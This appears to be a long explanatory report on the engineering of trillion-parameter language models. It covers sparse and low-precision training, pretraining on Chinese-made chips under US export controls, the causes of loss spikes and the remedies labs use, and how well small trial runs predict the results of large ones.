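Sparsity makes by far the largest difference. A dense ten-trillion-parameter model would take 27 times as much arithmetic as the sparse one on the same text, or about 19 years on the 10,000 H800s. But sparse models need more communication, and slow links were the H800's weakness. A token with eight experts might have to cross the slow network to eight different servers, so DeepSeek limited V3 to four servers per token. The GPUs inside each server then passed the token on over faster links. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the newer model drops this limit after a redesign of how work is divided among chips.

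Lower precision helps because an H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers have to be rounded more coarsely. One common 8-bit format has only eight steps between 1 and 2, and its largest value is 448. Developers have to scale each group of numbers to fit that range, and one very large value pushes the others in its group toward zero. DeepSeek therefore gave V3 a separate scale for every 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an extreme value could reduce the accuracy of only the others in its group. It also kept sensitive parts, such as the router, at higher precision. Because of these higher-precision parts and the time spent on communication, V3's measured speed was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

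DeepSeek went further with V4 and used 4-bit weights for the routed experts. The format saves memory and data movement when the model generates text, but it does not reduce the arithmetic of pretraining. DeepSeek did not introduce 4-bit training until post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that on existing chips, multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, although future hardware could in theory be a third more efficient.

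The third saving comes from attention. The standard method compares a token a million places into a text with a million stored entries. V4 uses two kinds of compressed attention. One merges small groups of entries into single entries, then compares the token with only a selection of them. The other merges much larger groups and compares the token with all the merged entries. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache memory as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

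Most pretraining uses much shorter texts, where attention is a small part of the computation, so these savings matter mostly for serving and for reinforcement learning on long answers. They still help a lab that is short of chips, because a server that can hold ten times as many long conversations frees other servers for training.

Chinese labs publish these methods, so none of them gives a lab a lasting advantage in model size. An American company can use the same methods with many more GPUs.

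### Training on Chinese-made chips

Announcements that a model "runs on" Chinese chips can refer to serving the finished model, post-training it, or pretraining it. Serving is the easiest because it needs no gradients or optimizer state, and a failure usually affects only a few requests. Post-training changes the weights but uses far less data than pretraining. Full pretraining needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months.

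| Model | Chips | What the developer or press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters (2025) | about 6,000 Huawei Ascend | Full pretraining |
| DeepSeek's planned successor to R1 (2025) | Huawei Ascend | Failed training; chips used for serving |
| DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (2026) | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training of all parameters |
| Moore Threads run, 236 billion parameters | Moore Threads GPUs | A training run |

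Pangu Ultra MoE is the strongest evidence that full pretraining is possible. Huawei designed the model around its own chips and reported in May 2025 that training used 30% of their peak speed. The model has 39 billion active parameters, and Huawei said when it released the weights that it was trained on about 19 trillion tokens. Training therefore took roughly 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one and a half times as much as Kimi K2. If each chip peaked at 300 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is typical of the Ascend 910B, pretraining would have taken 10 to 14 weeks. The ten-trillion-parameter run would take the same cluster four to five years.

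Huawei had advantages that its customers lack, because it makes the chips, writes their software and could choose a model shape that suited both. DeepSeek's attempt is a better test of whether an outside lab could switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use them after its R1 model became famous that January. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for serving, and the new model was late.

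The account depends on unnamed sources, but it plausibly attributes the failure to unstable chips, slower connections between them and weaker software. It also concerns only one lab in the first half of 2025, so it can't show that the same attempt would fail today.

By June 2026, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had carried out post-training on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team updated all the parameters, whereas many less demanding methods freeze the model and train a small addition to it. Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster had 128 terabytes, about five times the 26 terabytes that standard training state for this model would take.

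The result shows that the model fits on the cluster and that the software can calculate and apply updates at this scale, but not that the cluster could have produced the model. At the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for Pangu, pretraining V4-Pro on 1,000 of these chips would take about 480 days without interruptions.

Moore Threads, a Beijing company that designs GPUs, provides evidence from outside Huawei. Its run had 236 billion parameters, a third as many as Pangu Ultra MoE and about a twelfth as many as K3. As with the runs on Frontier and the Sunway supercomputer, the parameter count alone doesn't show how far training went.

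Chinese developers are clearly preparing to use more domestic hardware. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) cites a report by the brokerage Donghai Securities that describes a rapid move to trillion-parameter models fully adapted to Chinese chips. Such adaptation often means serving the model on those chips rather than training it on them, so a model trained on Nvidia GPUs can still be fully adapted to Huawei's Ascend chips.

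### Why the domestic chips are hard to use

The first difficulty is making enough of them. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of usable chips is roughly

yield = *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. A chip of 6 square centimeters with 0.15 defects per square centimeter has a yield of 41%. Halving the defects raises it to 64%. AI chips suffer more than phone chips because they are so large, and printing a layer in several passes gives defects more opportunities to appear. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. At 40%, a factory has to make five chips to get two that work.

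Each processor then needs HBM. A 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so a million stacks are enough for only 125,000 chips. Chinese companies bought foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, but that stock is finite. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, would use the company's own HBM. Until Chinese factories can make HBM in large quantities, better processor yields alone won't produce many more finished AI chips.

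Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses optical links to join 384 of the 910Cs into one scale-up domain with 49 terabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that the system has about 1.7 times the arithmetic throughput of a GB200 rack but uses around four times the power. That can be acceptable in China, which has ample electricity, but the system also needs many more chips and optical parts, each of which can fail.

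Software problems are harder to fix by adding hardware. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has been in use since 2007, and most AI code is written for it. To move to Ascend chips, a lab must replace or rewrite the small programs, called kernels, that perform each operation. A new kernel can run too slowly or produce small errors that appear only after many training steps. DeepSeek wrote some of V4's kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language that saves programmers' time. Such code is usually easier to move to another chip, but engineers still have to tune and test it there.

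### The effect on model size

One view is that export controls have failed to limit the size of Chinese models. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have 2.8 and 2.4 trillion parameters, more than any American model of disclosed size except the Grok models, going by Musk's figures. A lab with 10,000 older GPUs could have trained either model in about ten weeks if it used 40 trillion tokens. The extra parameters in a sparse model mostly take up memory, and 10,000 of these GPUs have about 800 terabytes.

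People who think the controls work can cite Chinese developers' own statements about compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem and money was not. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to fewer training FLOP, which the company plans to increase. Moonshot's reported search for compute is consistent with this. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as seeking more Blackwell GPUs for a model significantly larger than K3. Moonshot also looked at European data centers, mostly for serving but with questions about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

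If Moonshot trained K3 on chips that the export controls cover, K3 is also only weak evidence that the controls don't matter. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who says this may have happened outside China. If that is right, Chinese labs trained these models while the rental market was open, so the models don't show what would have happened if the controls had covered rentals.

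The two views can be reconciled, because the controls limit a lab's computing budget but the lab decides how to use it. It can keep the total parameter count high and use less computing on active parameters, training tokens, experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Labs have good reason to do this, since extra experts improve a model while adding almost no arithmetic. The controls are therefore likely to reduce how thoroughly labs train models of around three trillion parameters, or how many they attempt, more than they reduce the models' size.

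Export controls are most likely to limit model size at ten trillion parameters, where labs have much less room to economize. The training run occupies 10,000 H800s for most of a year, and chips of that class are hard to replace. Few H200s reached China after Washington began to license them in January 2026, and Nvidia said in November that it would stop selling them there. Without them, a Chinese lab would need Blackwell chips, a much larger stock of older chips or tens of thousands of Ascends. Serving the model to many users would require even more chips.

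### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are a few months behind, according to the latest measurements. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). DeepSeek itself estimated in April that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning.

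Raschka's figures are a good reason not to attribute these lags to export controls. Amazon can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed leaders, twice as far as Moonshot's model. Something other than access to chips must account for much of the difference between companies.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If compute were the only difference between labs, a three-month gap would correspond roughly to a factor of 2^(3/8), or 1.3, in compute, and a gap of six and a half months to a factor of about 1.8. The real differences in resources are far larger. Epoch AI's projection for OpenAI's research compute in 2025 was about 40 times what Z.ai spent in the year that Denain and Wu studied.

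Chinese labs must therefore be making up most of the difference in other ways. They can copy published methods, skip experiments that others have already run, train on the outputs of American models and use chips abroad. The gap reflects all of these together, and there is no comparison group of Chinese labs with free access to chips. The measurements also leave out American companies' unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems on each side could be more than three months.

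## Loss spikes and how they are prevented

A lab with enough chips can still lose a training run because numbers inside the model grow out of control. The usual sign is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. *K2-Horizon* describes a bad one in its largest model, which has about 375 billion parameters. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers discarded that stretch of training and restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) from about 2,100 steps before the jump.

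### Spikes, slow divergence and hidden damage

The loss always fluctuates a little because some batches of text are harder than others, so counting spikes requires a threshold. The K2-Horizon team used

*z* = (*y* − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where *y* is the current loss, *m* the median of recent losses and MAD the median distance of recent losses from their running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped. A spike starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps.

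Most spikes are brief. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, with a *z* of about 15, and training continued unaffected. Half the spikes in the first phase of that run lasted four steps or fewer.

A slow divergence wastes more compute. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens at several learning rates (the setting that scales each update). Two runs had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the loss of the run with the higher learning rate rose steadily and never recovered. They call this a time-bomb spike. By the time it shows, the lab has used most of the compute for the run, and the latest checkpoints probably already contain the problem.

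Training can also go wrong without a visible change in the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) reports that, in an MoE model with 196 billion parameters, the outputs of a few experts grew explosively while the training loss hardly changed. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately reduced the precision of part of the attention calculation in an 8-billion-parameter model. The weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient size were still falling. This was a single run with an artificial fault, but it is a good reason not to treat a falling loss as proof that a run is healthy.

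### Why rolling back is not enough

Google's PaLM, a dense model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters, had about 20 loss spikes during training. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the loss did not spike again at the same point. When the team trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the spikes required both those batches and a model in a vulnerable state.

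A rollback can therefore work once, because different data or slightly different rounding lets the model avoid the dangerous combination, but it doesn't remove the vulnerability. If some weights have been growing for weeks, they are still large in the checkpoint and will keep growing after the restart. In small models, Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes, but the model learned less well.

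In one phase of the K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and the system restarted training from step 199,500. In five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked again within a few steps of it. Rolling back further, to step 196,000, got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The system restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got training past that stretch.

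The run had 40 rollbacks that went back further than the latest checkpoint. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens (0.9% of the run). The size of the gradients gave clear warning of a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the K2-Horizon team suspects that even this was part of the spike itself.

DeepSeek had a similar experience with V4. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that rollbacks restored the run temporarily but did not stop spikes from recurring, so the company looked for ways to change the conditions that caused them. Other labs have also tried to address the causes of spikes, which involve several mechanisms.

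### Attention scores that grow too large

In an attention layer, each token has a query vector *q* and a key vector *k*. The score, or logit, that determines how much token *i* draws on token *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the vectors' lists of numbers. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, by taking *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

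Suppose a softmax is taken over only two tokens, whose logits differ by Δ. The larger weight is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is *p*(1 − *p*). This derivative is about 0.20 when Δ is 1, 0.00005 when Δ is 10, and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when Δ is 100. By then the softmax has saturated. One token receives nearly all the weight, and almost no gradient gets through to correct a wrong choice.

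Very large logits also make the layer unstable. If two tokens both have logits near 1,000, a 1% change in one logit shifts it by 10 and changes the ratio of their attention weights by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. An ordinary update can therefore switch the layer's attention from one token to another, and later layers then receive inputs very different from the ones they have adapted to.

Moonshot ran into this problem when it scaled up the Muon optimizer. In a test model with 53 billion total parameters, the largest logits soon exceeded 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes and sometimes to divergence, according to *Kimi K2*. Moonshot saw the problem less often with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

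A common remedy is query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length before multiplying them. If each has length √*d*, no logit can exceed √*d*, or about 11 when *d* is 128, although a learned scale factor can raise this limit. The method adds little arithmetic, but it needs the full keys. K2's form of attention keeps only a compressed version of the keys when it generates text, so Moonshot could not use query-key normalization. Another option is to pass the logits through a function that levels off at a maximum, but the query-key products can still grow too large before they reach it.

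Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. Attention layers do their calculation in several parallel parts called heads. After each update, QK-Clip takes the largest logit *S* that each head produced in the batch and compares it with a threshold τ. If *S* is larger, it computes γ = τ/*S* and rescales the head's query and key weights:

*W*_q ← √γ × *W*_q

*W*_k ← √γ × *W*_k

Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so multiplying both sets of weights by √γ multiplies the logit by γ. K2's threshold was 100, so for a head whose largest logit has reached 400, γ is 0.25. Both sets of weights halve, and the same text would now give a logit of 100. Heads below the threshold are left unchanged, which matters because only a few heads develop excessively large logits. K2's heads also share one part of the key, so Moonshot left that part unchanged and multiplied the matching part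 of each query by the full γ.

K2's largest logits quickly reached 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, then settled into a lower range. The run processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike. This is strong evidence that QK-Clip works, but Moonshot did not train a full-size K2 without it, so the evidence that K2 needed it comes from the smaller model.

The method adds little arithmetic, but engineers have to obtain the largest logit. Huang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation of attention, never stores the full table of logits. Engineers must therefore modify FlashAttention or recalculate the logits.

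### Outliers inside the experts

Most recent models use a design called SwiGLU inside each expert. It computes

output = *W*_d × [SiLU(*W*_g *x*) ⊙ (*W*_u *x*)]

where *x* is the token's list of numbers, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*^−*z*). For large positive *z*, SiLU(*z*) is almost equal to *z*, so each entry is roughly the product of a gate value and a linear value. If training makes the two sets of weights respond to the same inputs, both values can grow together. When both rise from 10 to 50, their product rises from 100 to 2,500.

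StepFun found this kind of growth in its deepest layers, usually in just one or two experts per layer. *Step 3.5 Flash* attributes it partly to very common pairs of tokens. An expert can specialize in such a pair and make its prediction more certain by producing ever larger outputs, and the standard layer design doesn't limit their size. Muon makes this worse by amplifying updates that keep pointing in the same direction. The loss didn't show the problem, so StepFun tracked the ratio of the largest expert output to the median in each layer.

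StepFun then compared two remedies. Shrinking the affected experts' weights, much as QK-Clip does in attention, only delayed the growth, while limiting the values inside the experts stopped it.

DeepSeek used the same kind of limit throughout V4's training. It clamped SwiGLU's linear values to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate values at 10. The gate needs no lower limit because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Each product therefore stays between −100 and 100. Clamping adds almost no computation. Values beyond the limit pass back no gradient, so a limit that is too tight could stop the model from learning something useful, but DeepSeek saw no loss of performance.

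Clamping can also help a run that has already started to spike. InfiX AI added it to its 209-billion-parameter model partway through training, after obvious spikes. *InfiX-V1* traces the spikes to outliers in the last three layers, where 99% of values were below 10. The team set the limit at 16 so that it affected only the outliers. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without clamping, and the team never had to roll back.

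Kimi K3 needed a different solution because it shortens each token's list for the routed experts and lengthens it again afterward, which sends the data through nearly four matrix multiplications in a row. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, values on this path began to grow uncontrollably at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot added a normalization step before the list is lengthened. It also replaced SwiGLU with SiTU-GLU, a function that genaiassembling describes as responding normally to small values and having a ceiling for large ones.

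Values can also grow from layer to layer. V4 carries four parallel versions of each token's list of values between layers and mixes them with a learned matrix. If each of its 61 layers made the values 10% larger, they would end up 335 times as large. DeepSeek found that training was often unstable when it used an earlier version of this design in models with many layers. It therefore required each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that add up to 1, which guarantees that mixing never makes the values larger overall.

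### Routers that overload or starve experts

The router uses a softmax to turn its scores for the experts into probabilities. Uneven routing can slow down GPUs or fill their memory. It can also create a feedback loop in which an expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and then receives even more tokens. An expert that receives almost no tokens takes up memory without improving the model.

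Huang and colleagues analyze a simplified version of this loop by tracking the gap between the leading expert's score and a competitor's. In one step, the gap changes on average by ηγ, with a variance of about η²σ²/*B*, where η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the feedback, σ² the noise from a single example and *B* the batch size. Doubling the learning rate quadruples the variance and halving the batch size doubles it, so large updates and small batches make it easier for one expert to pull ahead by chance. Positive feedback then widens the lead.

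Developers usually counteract the loop by adjusting the scores. DeepSeek gives each expert a bias, which it lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underloaded, in steps of 0.001 for most of V4's training. For K3's 896 experts, Moonshot instead calculates each bias directly from the distribution of scores. According to genaiassembling, the more common method, which adds a penalty to the loss when the load is uneven, is very hard to tune with so many experts.

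An even load does not guarantee healthy experts. Each token's probabilities can collapse onto a single expert while different tokens favor different experts, so the totals look balanced. StepFun also saw experts whose outputs faded toward zero even though the router kept sending them tokens. It names two main causes:

- The shared expert, which processes every token, can drown out the routed experts, so developers need to set the relative scale of the two explicitly.
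- Forcing an even load within every small piece of a batch can stop experts from specializing, so StepFun prefers to balance over the whole batch.

Dead experts are especially misleading in very large models because they still count toward the total parameters. Finding them requires a lot of monitoring. StepFun's 4,096 GPUs produced nearly 6 million measurements per step, and collecting them in the main training program would have roughly doubled the time per step. Collecting them on a separate server reduced the delay to about a tenth of a second.

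Router z-loss, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, keeps the scores themselves from growing too large. It adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (ln Σ *e*^*s*ᵢ)²

where the *s*ᵢ are the scores of all the experts for one token. With 128 experts and λ = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.02 if every score is 0 and 0.62 if every score is 20. This discourages saturation at almost no computing cost. But the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text, so a large λ can keep the router from clearly preferring the best expert. It also doesn't balance the load.

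DeepSeek found that loss spikes in V4 always occurred with outliers in the MoE layers, and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. Its remedy is anticipatory routing, in which the model processes the text at step *t* with its current parameters but chooses experts with the parameters from a number of steps earlier. An abrupt change in the weights then can't immediately change which experts process which tokens. To avoid keeping two copies of the model, the system reads the batch for step *t* in advance, runs it through the model as it is at that point, and saves the choice of experts until step *t*.

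This extra pass makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek used it only when necessary. When the system detected a spike, it rolled back a short distance, trained with anticipatory routing for a while and then returned to normal training. If anticipatory routing is on for 5% of the steps, the whole run takes about 1% longer.

### Rounding errors

The 16-bit format BF16 can represent enormous numbers but not precisely. The gap between neighboring values, 1/128 just above 1, grows to 2 just above 256 and 32 just above 4,096. InfiX AI traced many of its spikes to rounding in small but sensitive parts of the model:

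- Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to a token's position. In BF16, position 5,001 would become 4,992. For the fastest rotation, at one radian per token, this is an error of more than a full turn. Using BF16 here caused noticeably more spikes early in training.
- Two experts with scores of 0.500 and 0.501 would both get 0.5, so rounding could change which one the router selects.
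- A count of an expert's tokens would stop at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. The load-balancing biases depend on these counts.

*InfiX-V1* used 32-bit numbers for these parts. The extra cost was negligible because they are a tiny share of the computation.

StepFun found a similar weakness in Muon, which repeats a matrix calculation six times to compute each update. In BF16, rounding errors occasionally built up into extreme values and caused sharp loss spikes that the run did not recover from. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the spikes, which suggested a numerical cause. StepFun switched only this calculation to FP16, another 16-bit format with a smaller range but eight times the precision, and the spikes did not return.

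Rounding also explains a puzzle about time-bomb spikes. The model's last layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary gradient step leaves the average of this layer's output vectors unchanged, because their gradients add up to zero. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which differs between common and rare tokens, so the updates don't cancel out and all the logits can drift up or down together.

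In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax. But in BF16, logits of 1,000 and 1,001 both round to 1,000, so the model treats two tokens as equally likely when one should be 2.7 times as likely as the other. Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on about 28 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The model with the lowest precision in its last layer diverged first, one with mixed precision diverged later, and one with a 32-bit last layer remained stable throughout.

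Several remedies work in this setting, and all kept the rounding error small. They include 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer, a z-loss on its logits, and plain gradient descent with momentum in place of Adam for that layer. Chen and colleagues used high learning rates and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, so their results identify a possible cause of loss spikes in larger models but don't show how common it is there.

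Errors that always point the same way are especially harmful. After *n* updates, random errors add up to roughly √*n* times their typical size, while a constant bias adds up to *n* times its size. If the bias in each update is only 1% as large as the typical random error, its total equals that of the random errors after 10,000 updates and is ten times as large after a million. This is how low-precision attention can damage a model long before the loss changes. Faulty chips can also produce wrong numbers, but these low-precision errors occur on chips that work as designed.

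Sometimes developers can redesign a calculation so that its numbers always fit the format. Part of K3's attention gradually fades out older information, and a fast way to compute it requires dividing by the total fading over a block of 16 tokens. According to study notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot limited the fading to a factor of *e*⁻⁵ per token. The divisor is therefore at least *e*⁻⁸⁰, so its reciprocal stays below 6 × 10³⁴, within BF16's maximum of about 3 × 10³⁸. At *e*⁻⁶ per token, the reciprocal could reach 5 × 10⁴¹ and overflow. The limit also sped up the calculation, because K3 no longer needed a slow special method for some blocks.

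### Updates that are too large

At each step, Adam updates its running averages of each gradient *g* and of its square, here called *m* and *v*:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

update = η × *m*/√*v*

Dividing by √*v* normally keeps the updates at a similar size whether the gradients are large or small. But *v* takes time to adjust. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then jumps to 1 and stays there. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, *m* grows much faster than √*v*, and after 12 steps the update is about 6.6 times its normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, it never exceeds 1.1 times its normal size. The K2-Horizon team, InfiX AI and Chen and colleagues all used 0.95. The drawback is that *v* is noisier, because the average covers fewer steps.

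Many labs also clip gradients, which means shrinking the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. The K2-Horizon run did this on about 1.5% of steps in its first phase and 0.5% in its second, but still had hundreds of spikes.

Lowering the learning rate makes every update smaller but may slow learning. Most K2-Horizon models kept their highest learning rate throughout pretraining, and between a third and just over half of their spikes came after the first 40% of the run. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell gradually, 9% came that late. The team thinks the constant rate is the likely reason for the late spikes, though the models also differed in size and data.

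Preventing every spike may not be desirable. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the prediction error by 1 − ηλ*s*², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves and *s* is the size of the input. If ηλ*s*² is 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the target and increases the error by half. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) proves that a large enough spike reduces λ in certain shallow networks. The network then settles in a flatter region of the loss, which researchers often associate with better performance on new data. The proof covers very simple networks that learn from one example at a time, so engineers can't use it to determine which spikes in a trillion-parameter run are harmless.

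### Does instability still stop large runs?

Recent reports describe instability as a problem that developers can manage.

| Model | Total parameters | Pretraining tokens | Reported instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion, dense | 780 billion | About 20 spikes |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | No spikes |
| Step 3.5 Flash (2026) | 196 billion | about 17 trillion | One brief spike |
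| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | Recurring spikes until DeepSeek changed the training method |
| InfiX-V1 (2026) | 209 billion | 13.4 trillion | Spikes, but no rollbacks |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | about 375 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 rollbacks |

The spike counts are not strictly comparable. Moonshot and StepFun based theirs on plots of the loss at every step, while the K2-Horizon team's formula also counts small jumps that are easy to overlook. The K2-Horizon team's largest model had 154 spikes by that formula in the training that led to the final version, and 222 more in stretches that the team discarded.

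Even so, total size doesn't determine stability. K2 has almost three times as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model and had far less trouble. Within the K2-Horizon family, the 7-billion-parameter model had 43 rollbacks, while the 32-billion-parameter model had 13 on the same batches of data. The smaller model used twice the learning rate, which may partly explain the difference.

Nobody fully understands why the remedies work, which is the main reason for caution. *DeepSeek-V4* states that the theory behind anticipatory routing and clamping is still an open question. *K2-Horizon* credits a new form of normalization with making training much more stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model used it and had 43 rollbacks, while the smallest model did not use it and had only three. Remedies also don't always carry over to new designs. Query-key normalization didn't suit K2's attention,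 and K3 needed a new activation function.

The published record is also biased toward successful runs, because labs write technical reports about models they release. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips, for example, became public through a newspaper report that cited unnamed sources. The table above could look the same even if a third of all trillion-parameter runs had diverged beyond repair.

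If a lab keeps good checkpoints, a spike mostly just costs it money. K2-Horizon's deepest rollback discarded 0.9% of its run. Repeating the same share of the ten-trillion-parameter run priced earlier at about $290 million would cost roughly $2.6 million. A slow divergence could cost far more, since the lab would have to return to a checkpoint from before the drift began, if it still had one. Without a theory, engineers have to find out by experiment whether a clamp at 10 or a logit threshold of 100 will be enough for a model several times the size of K3.

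## Whether small trial runs predict a large one

Engineers do most of their experiments on smaller models, because a complete trial at full size would cost as much as the run itself. Trying just five learning rates on the ten-trillion-parameter model would take five runs at about $290 million each. A short speed test of the full model won't reveal a drift that takes weeks to appear. Labs therefore train a ladder, a series of models of increasing size with the same basic design, and extrapolate from the trend.

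*Meta Expert* (2026), a paper on sharing experts between layers, trains models at four sizes, with 12, 16, 20 and 24 layers. The models get wider as they get deeper, and each trains on roughly the best amount of data for its compute. Every layer has 128 routed experts and uses eight for each token. The 16-layer model has about 2 billion total parameters, so a lab planning a trillion-parameter run would need either to train larger trial models or to extrapolate the trend a long way.

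### Predicting the loss

To predict the loss of a large run, developers usually fit a curve such as

*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*^*b*

to the small runs, where *C* is training compute and *E* is again the loss that no model can remove. This floor matters a great deal. Suppose that the true floor is 1.5 and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss. A lab that has trained the first three models below could also fit a simpler curve with no floor, and it would match all three to within 1%.

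| Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Prediction without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 10²¹ | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 10²² | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 10²³ | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.62 | 1.26 |

The simpler curve predicts a loss that is 4% too low one step beyond the data and 22% too low at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the predicted loss is impossible. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page of fits to real models, notes the same bias at very large compute. The page's predictions also get worse when the user removes the largest of the small runs.

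MIT News describes thousands of possible ways to construct a scaling law, so a lab can easily find one that fits after the fact. A forecast published before the large run is much better evidence that small runs can predict its result. Marin, an open research project, has made at least two such forecasts. According to the model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 129 billion parameters had a lower loss than the forecast 2.252.

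Both runs used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. An error of 0.2% also matters more than its size suggests, because the loss falls so slowly as compute increases. At 10²⁶ FLOP in the example above, a 0.2% difference in loss corresponds to about 20% of the compute.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In a simple image-recognition network, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best rate changed about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192.

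The reason is that a neuron in a wider layer adds up more small changes. In a layer of width *n*, each neuron sums *n* products of weights and inputs. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η at any width, and these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so one step changes the sum by about η × *n*. The random starting weights don't line up with the inputs, and developers choose their size so that the initial sum is about equally large at any width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of a step relative to the initial sum.

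The maximal update parameterization (muP) compensates for this. For the matrices inside the network, its rule with Adam is

η_large = η_small × *n*_small/*n*_large

so a rate of 0.008 at width 1,024 becomes 0.001 at width 8,192. Other rules cover the starting weights and the output layer. Using muP, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining the larger model.

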